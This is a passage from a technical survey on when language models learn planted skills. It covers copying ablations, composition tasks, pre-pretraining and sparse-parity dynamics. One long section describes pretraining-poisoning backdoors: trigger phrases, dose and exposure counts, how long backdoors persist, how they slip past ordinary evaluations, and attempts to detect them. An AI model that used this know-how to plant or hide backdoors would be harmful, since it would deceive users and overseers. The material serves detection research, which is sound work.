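The HAPAX model could still do in-context learning that doesn't rely on copying. Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of copying it, such as naming a country's capital after seeing examples for other countries. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When they excluded those cases, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%,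 and the two started to improve at about the same point in training.

So the abrupt arrival of induction heads isn't a precondition for this kind of in-context learning. Researchers often track in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the normal model this difference jumped suddenly, but when Şahin and colleagues counted only positions that copying cannot predict, there was no jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. A detector that finds the natural transition is therefore mostly detecting copying. This makes planted copying a reasonable stand-in for that transition but a poor one for in-context learning in general.

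However, HAPAX not only removes the reward for copying but in effect trains the model not to copy. When the previous token has occurred before and the same token follows it again, that position is dropped from the loss. Among positions whose previous token has occurred before, this leaves only those where copying gives the wrong answer. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. The main comparison also used only one seed per condition, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

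Even so, some heads kept a weak induction pattern. To find out why, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained normal model, which carried information about each previous token, and fed it into an untrained model. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads responsible were among the strongest at the end of normal training. Some heads apparently have a bias towards induction from the start, so the formation step has to be defined as the step when the score crosses a threshold, not when it first rises above zero.

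### A rule learned within 24 steps

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, planted a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt then gives three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete the fourth, "big many wug". The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. The words and endings change with every prompt, so memorising them does not help.

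If *p*_copied and *p*_correct are the probabilities of these two answers, the model's preference for copying is

*P*(copy) = *p*_copied / (*p*_copied + *p*_correct).

Yang and colleagues also measured which part of the prompt controls the choice. They blocked the model's attention to the misleading ending (*-um* in the closest example), then separately to the deciding word in the question ("many"), and recorded how much each block changed ln(*p*_correct/*p*_copied). Their measure *D* is the size of the first change minus the size of the second. It is positive when the example has more influence and negative when the question does.

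They first followed the skill through the ordinary pretraining of an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, where nobody had planted it.

| What the model can do | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeat the new word | 11 billion |
| Add the right first ending | 76 billion |
| Write a combination shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Add the right second ending | 338 billion |
| Rely more on the question than on the closest example (*D* below zero) | 336 to 630 billion |
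| Rank the missing combination first more often than chance | 1,464 billion |
| Write the missing combination in 15% of cases | 3,586 billion |

The model had all the parts more than a trillion tokens before it could reliably choose the combination they make.

Yang and colleagues started the planted runs from a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model already trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. The model assigned the copied answer a high probability (*P*(copy) = 0.82) and almost never wrote the correct one. They trained it on another billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text with documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about combinations. The test used different words, endings and templates.

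At the first checkpoint, after 50 million tokens, *P*(copy) was near zero and the model wrote the correct answer 56% of the time. By the end it did so 99.4% of the time. In a model that continued on ordinary text alone, *P*(copy) stayed at about 0.84 and the rate of correct answers at about 1.3%. The loss on educational web text changed by no more than 0.0005 nats. This task is therefore a much cleaner plant than the copy snippets, since it caused a large change in behaviour with hardly any disturbance to the rest of the model.

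The acquisition step is less certain. Each step covered about 2.1 million tokens, so the first checkpoint came 24 steps after insertion. By then, *D* had already turned negative and accuracy had passed the threshold set by Yang and colleagues. The lag is therefore at most 24 steps, and the checkpoints are too far apart to tell which change came first.

The same limit prevented a comparison of two kinds of planted document. In runs with a 360-million-parameter model, one kind always required a combination missing from the document, and the other required only combinations already shown there on other words. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to count one as faster only if it crossed the thresholds at an earlier checkpoint. Both crossed at the first checkpoint, after 32 steps, so the researchers had to call it a tie.

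In a separate test, they fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task. They had predicted that *D* would turn negative at least 250 steps before accuracy rose, but both had changed by the first evaluation, at step 250. When they evaluated every 10 steps, accuracy passed chance at step 10 or 20 and *D* turned negative at step 20, so *D* did not change first as it does in ordinary pretraining. The model reached the same behaviour as in ordinary pretraining, but without the long interval in which the question controls the answer and the answer is still wrong. A detector that relies on that interval for early warning would have nothing to detect.

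Such fast learning probably depends on skills the model already has. SmolLM2 had trained on about six times as much text as OLMo 2 needed to acquire all the parts, though the two models differ in size and data. The link between the two kinds of document is also consistent with this, since the model could learn to produce missing combinations without practising any of them. If so, the insertion step marks when the model first encounters the planted format, not when it starts learning.

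But the habit of copying was not simply hiding a finished skill. When Yang and colleagues penalised the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer, those heads' attention to the misleading ending fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.01, but the 360-million-parameter model still never wrote the correct answer. Ordinary passages that define a term and later use it also had no effect on the larger model. The planted documents evidently taught something that was missing, but not everything the task requires.

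The documents also taught a narrow skill. It carried over to versions of the task with code symbols and with real Quechua word endings. But when the team trained small sets of additional weights for five larger models on the same documents, none of the models met the team's criterion for improvement on other tasks that require combining rules, and OLMo 2 lost 17 to 22 points on one of those tasks.

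### Synthetic data first, text afterwards

Pre-pretraining means training a model on synthetic data before any natural text. Researchers hope the model will develop mechanisms that later help it learn from text. Pre-pretraining is also useful for planting a skill, because the model cannot have already learned the skill from natural text.

A planted skill tends to fade once training switches to ordinary text. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of data: strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, grids of symbols that evolve under a hidden rule, and computer code. In one schedule, the first 5% of compute went to this data and the rest to web text. In the other, the same data made up 5% of every batch. Models on the first schedule learned the planted data, but their loss on it began to rise as soon as they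 switched to text. Models on the second schedule continued to improve on it.

A model may stop predicting brackets only because it no longer sees them, while the underlying mechanism remains. Stern and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the result for code, whose words and symbols also appear in ordinary text. Either way, interleaving avoids the loss of the skill.

Researchers disagree about whether training on synthetic data still helps after the switch to natural text. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, using some of the compute on synthetic data never gave a lower loss on natural text than using all of it on text. They also reproduced an earlier study in which the evolving grids improved perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, by 5.4%. When they changed only the scale of the random numbers used to initialise the token embeddings, the model without synthetic data improved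 by 9.0% and the grids' advantage disappeared. With extra compute for the synthetic phase, they found a benefit at 50 and 100 million tokens of text, but it was gone by a billion.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report lasting benchmark gains from training models on brackets for 500 steps before training them on one of four text mixtures. At 3 billion parameters, the bracket phase raised the average benchmark score by 1.3 points. Spending those 500 steps on ordinary text instead raised it by only 0.2 points, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. In two longer runs, the gains were still 1.2 and 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens.

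One group mainly reports loss and the other benchmark scores, but this may not explain why their results disagree, because Stern and colleagues also found few benchmark gains at equal compute. They point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the initialisation, which determined the result in Stern and colleagues' own reproduction. Most of Yamaguchi and colleagues' configurations were also run only once. Until someone repeats the larger experiments with both initialisations, it is hard to say how much of the gain is real.

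Any lasting gain may come from a mechanism that remains after the skill is lost, much as Zucchet and colleagues' models kept their attention patterns while forgetting the people they had learned about. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets improved the models' ability to repeat a list from earlier in the text in all 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, but did not consistently improve grammar. Closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it, so the models may have learned to retrieve information from a particular earlier position. Training on removing duplicates from a list, which didn't require this kind of retrieval, lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points. The lack of retrieval might explain why that task didn't help, but it hardly explains such a large drop.

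This means that an early plant in a detector test could change later natural transitions. A model that has already learned to look up earlier positions might form induction heads sooner, or with a smaller jump, than its twin. The twin therefore needs an equally long first phase of ordinary text.

### Why the date varies between seeds

Baherwani and colleagues showed on a repetition task that changing the seed can shift acquisition by thousands of steps, or prevent it altogether. Their further experiments point to attention as a cause. For each run, they took the last checkpoint before the model could complete a given prompt and the first one after. They then copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, so that its heads attended to the same positions in the prompt as the later model's. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, which suggests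 that the earlier model could already do most of the computation needed but was attending to the wrong positions.

A model can get stuck like this on an artificial task in which it reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1), and the three positions for each output stay the same throughout training. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and knowing two of the right bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the parity 0 or 1. The model therefore gets little indication that it is close until it attends to all three.

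In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, the loss on an output bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. One drop coincided with two attention heads focusing on the correct inputs. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers added a bias that steered attention towards the right positions, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The model evidently spent most of the delay finding the pattern, and its starting parameters affect how long that takes.

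The number of relevant positions also affects how hard a task is to learn. Models could always learn tasks in which each output depended on very few or nearly all of the inputs, but intermediate numbers became harder as the string grew, and with 32 bits the models failed to learn some of them. An experimenter can vary this number to make a planted task slower or faster to learn, although more runs will probably never learn the task if it is near the limit of what the model can learn.

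A single insertion step therefore leads to a distribution of acquisition steps. The mean is a poor summary because a run that never acquires the skill has no acquisition step to average. The median still works if such runs count as later than all the others. If four runs acquire the skill at steps 14,000, 15,000, 17,000 and 22,000 and a fifth never does, the median is 17,000.

The number of seeds determines how much such a result can show. With *n* independent runs, the true median falls outside the observed range only if all of them happen to land on the same side of it. The chance that the range contains it is thus

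1 − 2 · (1/2)*ⁿ*,

which is 75% for three seeds, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. With three seeds, an experimenter could easily mistake a lucky set of starting parameters for the effect of a higher dose.

Continuing several runs from one saved checkpoint takes less compute but doesn't fully solve this. The runs start with the same parameters and learned attention patterns and differ only in the data that follows, so their acquisition steps will probably be too close together. Branching from the checkpoints of several independently initialised runs would be safer.

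The spread in learning times across runs is useful for testing a detector. If the alarms come a fixed number of steps from the insertion step in every run, the detector is probably responding to the data. If they come later in the runs that learn later, it is more likely responding to the learning.

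## Backdoor triggers planted during pretraining

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, usually a rare phrase. Natural text teaches a model to copy, but it almost never contains the trigger, so the model can learn a backdoor only from the planted data. A twin run without that data should never show the behaviour. Ordinary evaluations miss it because their questions don't contain the trigger either. The experimenter knows the trigger and can test for the response at every checkpoint, and can therefore use a backdoor to check whether a detector finds a change that standard evaluations miss.

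Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters by making 0.1% of the pretraining data planted documents. One trigger made the models respond with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts, even after further training as chatbots. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish no more often than clean models.

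Three of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted were still measurable after the chatbot training, and for gibberish, planted text making up 0.001% of the training tokens was enough. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a smaller share always meant fewer planted tokens, and the results couldn't show whether the share or the number mattered. The researchers also took most of their measurements after the chatbot training, so it is unclear when the models learned the behaviours.

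### Choosing a response that shows during pretraining

The experimenter can date the onset only if the trigger produces a response that a partly trained model wouldn't give without it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a trigger that switches off a model's refusals is unsuitable, because a model that has only been through pretraining hasn't learned to refuse and continues harmful text like any other text. The trigger makes no visible difference until after safety training, however early the model learned it.

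The backdoor responses were producing gibberish and switching from English to German, both of which can be measured at any checkpoint. The language switch is easy to score objectively, and the score depends little on how capable the model is, so scores from early and late checkpoints are comparable.

With an unsuitable test, researchers can date the acquisition of a behaviour to the wrong phase of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models rarely showed the planted behaviour right after pretraining. It became common only after fine-tuning on clean data had taught them the format used in the test. Judged by that test, the models would appear to have acquired the behaviour during fine-tuning, although all the data that caused it came from pretraining.

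### Checking which rule the model learned

Souly and colleagues measured the language switch in three ways:

| Measure | Prompts | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | With the trigger | Share in which the model switches language |
| Clean accuracy | Without the trigger | Share in which it does not switch |
| Near-trigger accuracy | With a similar but different phrase | Share in which it does not switch |

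Near-trigger accuracy is necessary because a model can score perfectly on success rate and clean accuracy with the wrong rule. If it switches to German after any unfamiliar phrase, it scores 100% on both, but its near-trigger accuracy is zero. An acquisition step based on success rate alone would then mark when the model learned this simpler rule, rather than the one the experimenter planted.

When Souly and colleagues trained a model on several batches of only planted text, clean accuracy didn't change. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, but quickly returned to nearly 100% once the model went back to clean data. The model apparently learned to respond too broadly at first and then became more selective, so it acquired the response and the intended rule at different steps.

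Near-trigger accuracy also depends on which similar phrases the experimenter tests. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that two harmless language-switching triggers, planted during pretraining for other researchers to study, both work about 99% of the time in the largest Gaperon model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tests every order of the three words in one trigger on the 8-billion-parameter model. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders at least 96%, and the complete reversal 69.8%. The model had learned to recognise the words but largely ignored their order, which a test with entirely different words would not have revealed.

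Clean accuracy can also be too low. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on varying mixtures of planted and ordinary examples. When the planted examples outnumbered the ordinary ones, the models often gave the planted response without the trigger. An experimenter should therefore require all three scores to pass a threshold before counting the backdoor as acquired.

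### Exposures as a clock

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data, with three random seeds for each number.

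They used the gibberish response and measured it by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. They counted the backdoor as learned if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The models did not learn the backdoor with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The share of planted tokens differed more than 20-fold between the smallest and largest models. The last row of this table assumes, for illustration, that a model acquires the backdoor at its 200th exposure.

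| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 |
| Planted share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Average gap between planted documents | 48 million tokens | 1.04 billion tokens |
| Tokens seen by the 200th exposure | 9.6 billion | 208 billion |

Measured in tokens, the lag is more than 20 times as long in the larger model. Measured in exposures, it is the same.

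The spacing between exposures also affects how sudden the onset looks. If the success rate climbs from low to high over 50 exposures, the climb takes 2.4 billion tokens in the smaller model and 52 billion in the larger. A detector that looks for a jump within a fixed number of tokens might find the climb in the smaller model and miss it in the larger, although both models learned equally fast per exposure.

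The similar curves from these runs could mean that the number of planted documents a model has seen determines when it learns the backdoor, or that models learn backdoors at a similar relative stage of training. The curves can't separate these explanations on their own, because with 250 documents spread evenly, every model has seen 125 of them halfway through its run. Comparing runs with 250 and 500 documents helps, as do further experiments in which Souly and colleagues resumed training from a single checkpoint and varied the rate of planting. In those experiments, success again tracked the number of planted samples the model had seen.

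A larger model might also need fewer exposures but lose more between them, so that the two effects cancel out. The runs with half and twice the data test this by changing the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same. The change made little difference, but the range was only fourfold. If backdoors faded as quickly as the facts in Chang and colleagues' larger model, a gap four times as long would erase about 15% of each gain. Three seeds might be too few to detect an effect that small.

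The result also seems to conflict with the threshold that Gu and colleagues found in the share of planted data, possibly because their models had to store hundreds of thousands of facts, while a backdoor is a single association. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

Even for simple behaviours, the number of exposures only roughly predicts when a model will learn them. In *Pick Your Poison*'s (2026) fine-tuning experiments, the same number of planted examples produced success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples the model saw. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data, but near the minimum that worked, the outcome depended on the seed. Four runs with the same data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, yet their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other and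 did not indicate which models had learned the backdoor.

### Many planted samples in one batch

Souly and colleagues ran the resumed experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, mostly from a checkpoint about halfway through its training. Each batch held 1,024 sequences. Planted text made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in the batches that contained it, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

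The number of clean batches between planted batches hardly mattered. But when each planted batch contained more planted sequences, the model needed more planted sequences in total to learn the language switch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data, and that putting more planted sequences in each batch gives it fewer updates for the same number of sequences.

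As an extreme case, suppose that a model learns the backdoor after five planted batches, or about 512 planted sequences, at a density of 10%.

| What determines learning | Needed at 10% density | Needed at 50% density |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of sequences | 512 sequences in 5 updates | 512 sequences in 1 update |
| Only the number of updates | 512 sequences in 5 updates | 2,560 sequences in 5 updates |

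The results fell between the two cases. At higher densities the model needed more sequences but slightly fewer steps, which is closer to the second case. The optimiser may be part of the reason. Adam scales its updates, so five times as many similar examples in a batch don't move the parameters five times as far. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they present their own explanation as a hypothesis.

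A model trained on batches made up entirely of planted text needed about four batches, or 4,096 sequences, to reach a high success rate, whereas 250 documents were enough when scattered through a whole run. The two experiments used different models and responses, so density may not explain all of the gap. Either way, neither number applies to every setting.

They repeated this test from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, using the same low learning rate. About four batches were enough at all three, so the amount of earlier clean training had no clear effect. With the original learning rates the number was roughly the same, although the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier. The learning rate had a much larger effect in fine-tuning, where reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of planted examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90.

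Souly and colleagues also fitted a curve to the Pythia results:

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^*b*).

They describe *b* as the number of planted samples, but the formula agrees with their other results only if *b* counts fully planted batches. It then gives these values:

| Planted batches | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 90% |

The acquisition step would be the third batch under a 50% criterion and the fourth under an 80% criterion. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the whole transition would fall between two checkpoints.

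Experimenters should therefore report the lag in three units: training steps, planted samples seen, and updates that included planted data. They can also test a detector by planting the same documents close together in one run and far apart in another. If the detector responds to the model learning the backdoor, its alarms should come after a similar number of exposures in both runs, and so at different steps, whereas alarms triggered by a natural transition should come at the same step. A detector that reacts only to strange text could also follow the number of exposures, so this test needs a control run with unrelated planted text.

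### After the planted data stops

The language switch faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. In one run, the success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the forgetting of planted facts. Three mixtures that had all reached nearly 100% success declined differently. The success rate for one fell faster than for another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A high success rate at the end of planting therefore doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last.

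Planted behaviours may or may not survive later training. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero. But Hu and colleagues found that behaviours planted in pretraining can survive several later stages of training on clean data, especially in larger models.

### What forms inside the model

A model that learns to switch to French after a trigger already knows French, so it only has to learn to recognise the trigger and connect it to that ability. This is a much smaller change than forming induction heads.

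Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for this connection in three sizes of Gaperon model. They identified the ten attention heads that contributed most to the response to the trigger and the ten that contributed most to continuing ordinary text in the same language. The two sets shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for two random sets is below 0.01.

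The trigger seems to reach those shared parts by a separate route. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English in the activations of the 8-billion-parameter model. After the trigger, the probes classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Yet corrupting the activations at the last position in the prompt, in any layer, stopped the model from switching to French. Those activations therefore carried the information needed for the switch, but in a form that probes trained on natural French could not detect.

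A detector that tracks natural language features could therefore miss the trigger in most of the model's layers, while one that monitors the final layers might detect it. Both studies examined only finished models, so they don't show when the parts formed or whether any appeared before the behaviour.

### Detectors tested on backdoors

No published study appears to have applied a stage detector to a pretraining run and scored its alarms against when the model acquired a backdoor. The closest test, in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), used fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer in French after a trigger and saved five checkpoints over 160 steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how much more French the model produced with the trigger than without it, on a scale from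 0 to 1.

Their tool gets a model to describe its own unusual behaviour. It first compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral prompts. It then trains a small set of extra weights that keep this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. The hit rate is the share of 100 questions for which at least one of five answers describes the planted behaviour.

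| Checkpoint | Strength of the backdoor | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.00 | at most 8% |
| Step 100 | 0.26 | at most 8% |
| Step 120 onwards | 0.70 or more | above 50% |

The hit rate rose together with the behaviour, which is good evidence that the tool reflected what the model had learned. If the tool had only repeated what was in the fine-tuning data, the hit rate should have been high from the start. But the tool gave no early warning, and because there is no checkpoint between steps 100 and 120, the order in which they rose is unknown. The tool also needs the planted data, which a detector would not normally have, and the test covered only one behaviour in one run.

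Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked backdoors as image classifiers trained. They estimated how much information the last hidden layer carried about the input, and divided training into four phases. The network learned the planted images in the first phase. But they saw this by measuring planted and clean images separately, so they had to know which were planted. In some experiments they also altered 10% of the images, a far higher proportion than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

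*PoTS* (2025) presents a method that checks individual training updates for planted samples. It works in most of the models tested when at least about 10% of the samples in a step are planted. The method could help find the step where the samples were inserted, but it would not show when the model learned the behaviour.

### How closely a trigger resembles hidden behaviour

Ordinary tests miss the response to a planted trigger, as they would miss hidden behaviour that a model acquired naturally. But planted triggers are a poor stand-in for how such behaviour would develop. The planted documents repeatedly show the model the exact connection between cue and response. A behaviour that nobody put into the data would have to arise from many different examples, might have no single cue, and could take much longer to form. The experimenter also knows how to elicit a planted response, whereas finding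 a prompt that elicits a natural one may be the hardest part.

Some of Kutsyk and Zieliński's other models developed broader behaviour than their training data contained. One was trained only to answer questions about numbers with the names of former German cities. Its data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and imperial history unprompted. Another learned to give false answers to trivia questions and also gave them to other kinds of question. The experimenter still knows which data caused the behaviour and when the model first saw that data.

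Kutsyk and Zieliński's tool detected the broader behaviour in both models, though independent raters confirmed only about 30% of the reports that an automated judge had counted as describing it. They did not track these models across checkpoints. Doing so would show whether the broader behaviour appears with the trained one or later, and whether a detector that finds one also finds the other.

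## Finding one planted skill inside a smooth loss curve

A model can learn a planted skill within a few dozen steps without visibly changing the total training loss. The loss is an average over every token in the batch, and a planted skill usually affects very few of them. A detector's chance of finding the skill therefore depends on whether it uses only this average or finer-grained measurements, and on how much the experimenter reveals about the skill.

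### How far a planted skill moves the average

If a skill helps with a share *s* of the tokens and lowers the loss on each of them by *δ* nats, the average loss falls by *sδ*. Suppose that *s* is 0.09%, the share that Bordt and Pawelczyk's reasoning problems had in each batch, and that *δ* is 2 nats. The average then falls by

0.0009 × 2 = 0.0018 nats.

Even this assumes that the skill helps with every planted token. If it helps only with the answers, and those are a tenth of the planted text, the loss drops by 0.00018 nats.

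Some batches contain harder text than others, so the loss also goes up and down from step to step. This noise can be estimated roughly. If a batch has 1,024 sequences and the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,024, or about 0.016 nats, which is almost nine times the drop.

Averaging over many steps reduces the noise. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the batch average. The difference between the mean of *n* steps before the drop and the mean of *n* steps after it has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For the drop to be three times as large as this error, the number of steps on each side has to be

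*n* = 18*σ*² / (*sδ*)².

| Share of tokens the skill helps with | Drop in average loss | Steps to average on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0002 nats | about 110,000 |
| 0.09% | 0.0018 nats | about 1,400 |
| 1% | 0.02 nats | about 11 |
| 5% | 0.1 nats | 1 |

Halving the dose quadruples the number of steps needed. At a dose of 0.01%, the experimenter would need more steps on each side than Bordt and Pawelczyk's whole run contained.

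Ordinary learning also lowers the loss during those steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found that the loss of the Pythia models falls as a power of the number of steps, with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. With an exponent of 0.05 and a loss of 2.5 nats at step 50,000, the next 1,400 steps lower the loss by about 0.0035 nats, twice as much as the planted skill does. A detector would have to subtract this trend very accurately to isolate the skill's effect.

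A twin run provides the baseline trend, and most of the noise cancels because both runs train on the same batches, as the nearly identical loss curves of the OLMo runs showed. But Speck and Shepard measured a gap of 0.01 nats between twins after inserting a single passage, which is more than five times the drop in this example. Measuring loss on a fixed set of held-out text instead of the training batches also removes the batch noise, but text drawn only from the natural mixture contains nothing that the planted skill could help predict.

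### Many sharp drops in one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues built a task, multitask sparse parity, in which every skill is known and the total loss still looks smooth. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is on, indicating which of 500 subtasks to solve. Each subtask has its own three positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are on. A network that hasn't found a subtask's three positions can only guess, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on that subtask.

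The *i*-th subtask appears with probability proportional to *i*^−1.4, so the first makes up about 35% of the data and the 70th about 0.09%. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on fresh examples and measured the loss on each subtask separately. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau, then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

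They expected the time needed to learn a subtask to be inversely proportional to its frequency *p*. They found that it was proportional to *p*^−0.81, so rare subtasks were learned sooner than expected. By this relation, the 70th subtask takes about 120 times as long to learn as the first, compared with about 380 times under inverse proportion. The 71st is learned only about 1.6% later, so the drops in loss from the two almost certainly overlap. Learning the 70th lowers the average loss by 0.0006 nats.

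Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this smoothing in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In a run with 64 parity tasks of different frequencies, the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, but frequency didn't fully determine the order (rank correlation −0.80).

They also combined parities so that one task's loss could drop twice. The answer is 0 if the task's own parity and a parity shared with other tasks are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A model that has learned only the task's own parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0, which is half of the time. In the other half, the two answers are equally likely, so the model's average loss is half a bit, or 0.35 nats. One task's loss plateaued near this level, then dropped sharply when the model learned the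 shared parity. An experimenter who plants such a task should expect two transitions and shouldn't count the second alarm as false.

The order of learning can also depend on how often each task appears. Minniti and colleagues' model learned the simpler tasks first when they asked about the combined tasks only slightly more often than about the simpler tasks they build on. When they asked about the combined tasks five times as often, the model learned most of those first, apparently by a more direct route. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) extends sparse parity similarly, with examples in which two control bits are on and the answer is the parity of six bits.

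### Predicting later skills from the first

If learning times depend on frequency in a regular way, an experimenter can estimate when later skills will appear after seeing only one. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, did this for sparse parity with a simplified model. It represents how well the network has learned skill *k* by the product of two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so when both start small, the product hardly grows at first. Then each speeds up the other, and the product rises along an S-shaped curve:

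*R*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *C* · e^(−*c* · *p* · *t*)).

Here *R* goes from nearly 0 to 1 as the network learns the skill, *p* is the skill's frequency, *C* depends on the starting values, and *c* combines the learning rate, the scale of the answers and a correction factor. The correction is needed because a real network has to learn which bits matter, whereas the simplified model has the solution built in. Nam and colleagues fitted this factor, 1/22, to a network trained on a single skill.

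Without any further fitting, the formula predicted roughly when a network trained on five skills would begin to learn each of them. Time enters only through the product *p* · *t*, so a skill that is half as frequent starts twice as late and takes twice as long to learn. In their experiment, the *k*-th skill had a frequency proportional to *k*^−1.6. Suppose that the first skill reaches 5% of full strength at step 1,000 and 95% at step 1,500. The formula then gives these dates for the others:

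| Skill | Frequency relative to the first | Reaches 5% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | step 1,000 | step 1,500 |
| 2 | 0.33 | step 3,000 | step 4,500 |
| 3 | 0.17 | step 5,800 | step 8,700 |
| 4 | 0.11 | step 9,200 | step 13,800 |
| 5 | 0.08 | step 13,100 | step 19,700 |

The model is still learning the fourth skill when it begins learning the fifth. With more skills, the overlap increases because neighbouring skills become more similar in frequency and each transition gets longer.

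The same relation makes a low dose even harder to see than dilution alone would. A tenth of the dose gives a tenth of the drop in average loss, spread over ten times as many steps, so the slope is a hundred times shallower. With the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured, it would be about 65 times shallower.

The real networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. Nam and colleagues attribute this to each parity needing several hidden neurons, which learn at different speeds. The predictions should therefore be more reliable for an early criterion, such as 5%, than for a late one. In a small transformer, the time to reach 5% was also inversely proportional to frequency. Michaud and colleagues found a weaker dependence, possibly because they used Adam, which rescales its updates. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the five-skill network and added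 momentum for the transformer. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) varied Adam's settings on this task and found none for which the loss fell exactly as the simple theory predicts.

An experimenter could use this by planting several versions of one task at different frequencies, recording when the model learns the first, and predicting when it will learn the rest. The skills must be equally difficult, and learning one must not make another easier to learn, which is true of sparse parities but rarely of natural abilities. For natural abilities, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports the weaker but still useful result that the order in which skills emerge in pretraining is stable across model families and can be predicted from the models' internal representations.

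### When one token needs several skills

Sparse parity is unusually simple because each example depends on exactly one subtask. To see whether language works the same way, Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several. Using terms from genetics, they call the first kind monogenic, because a single skill would explain the drop, and the second polygenic. They concede that learning may be gradual, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one run per size.

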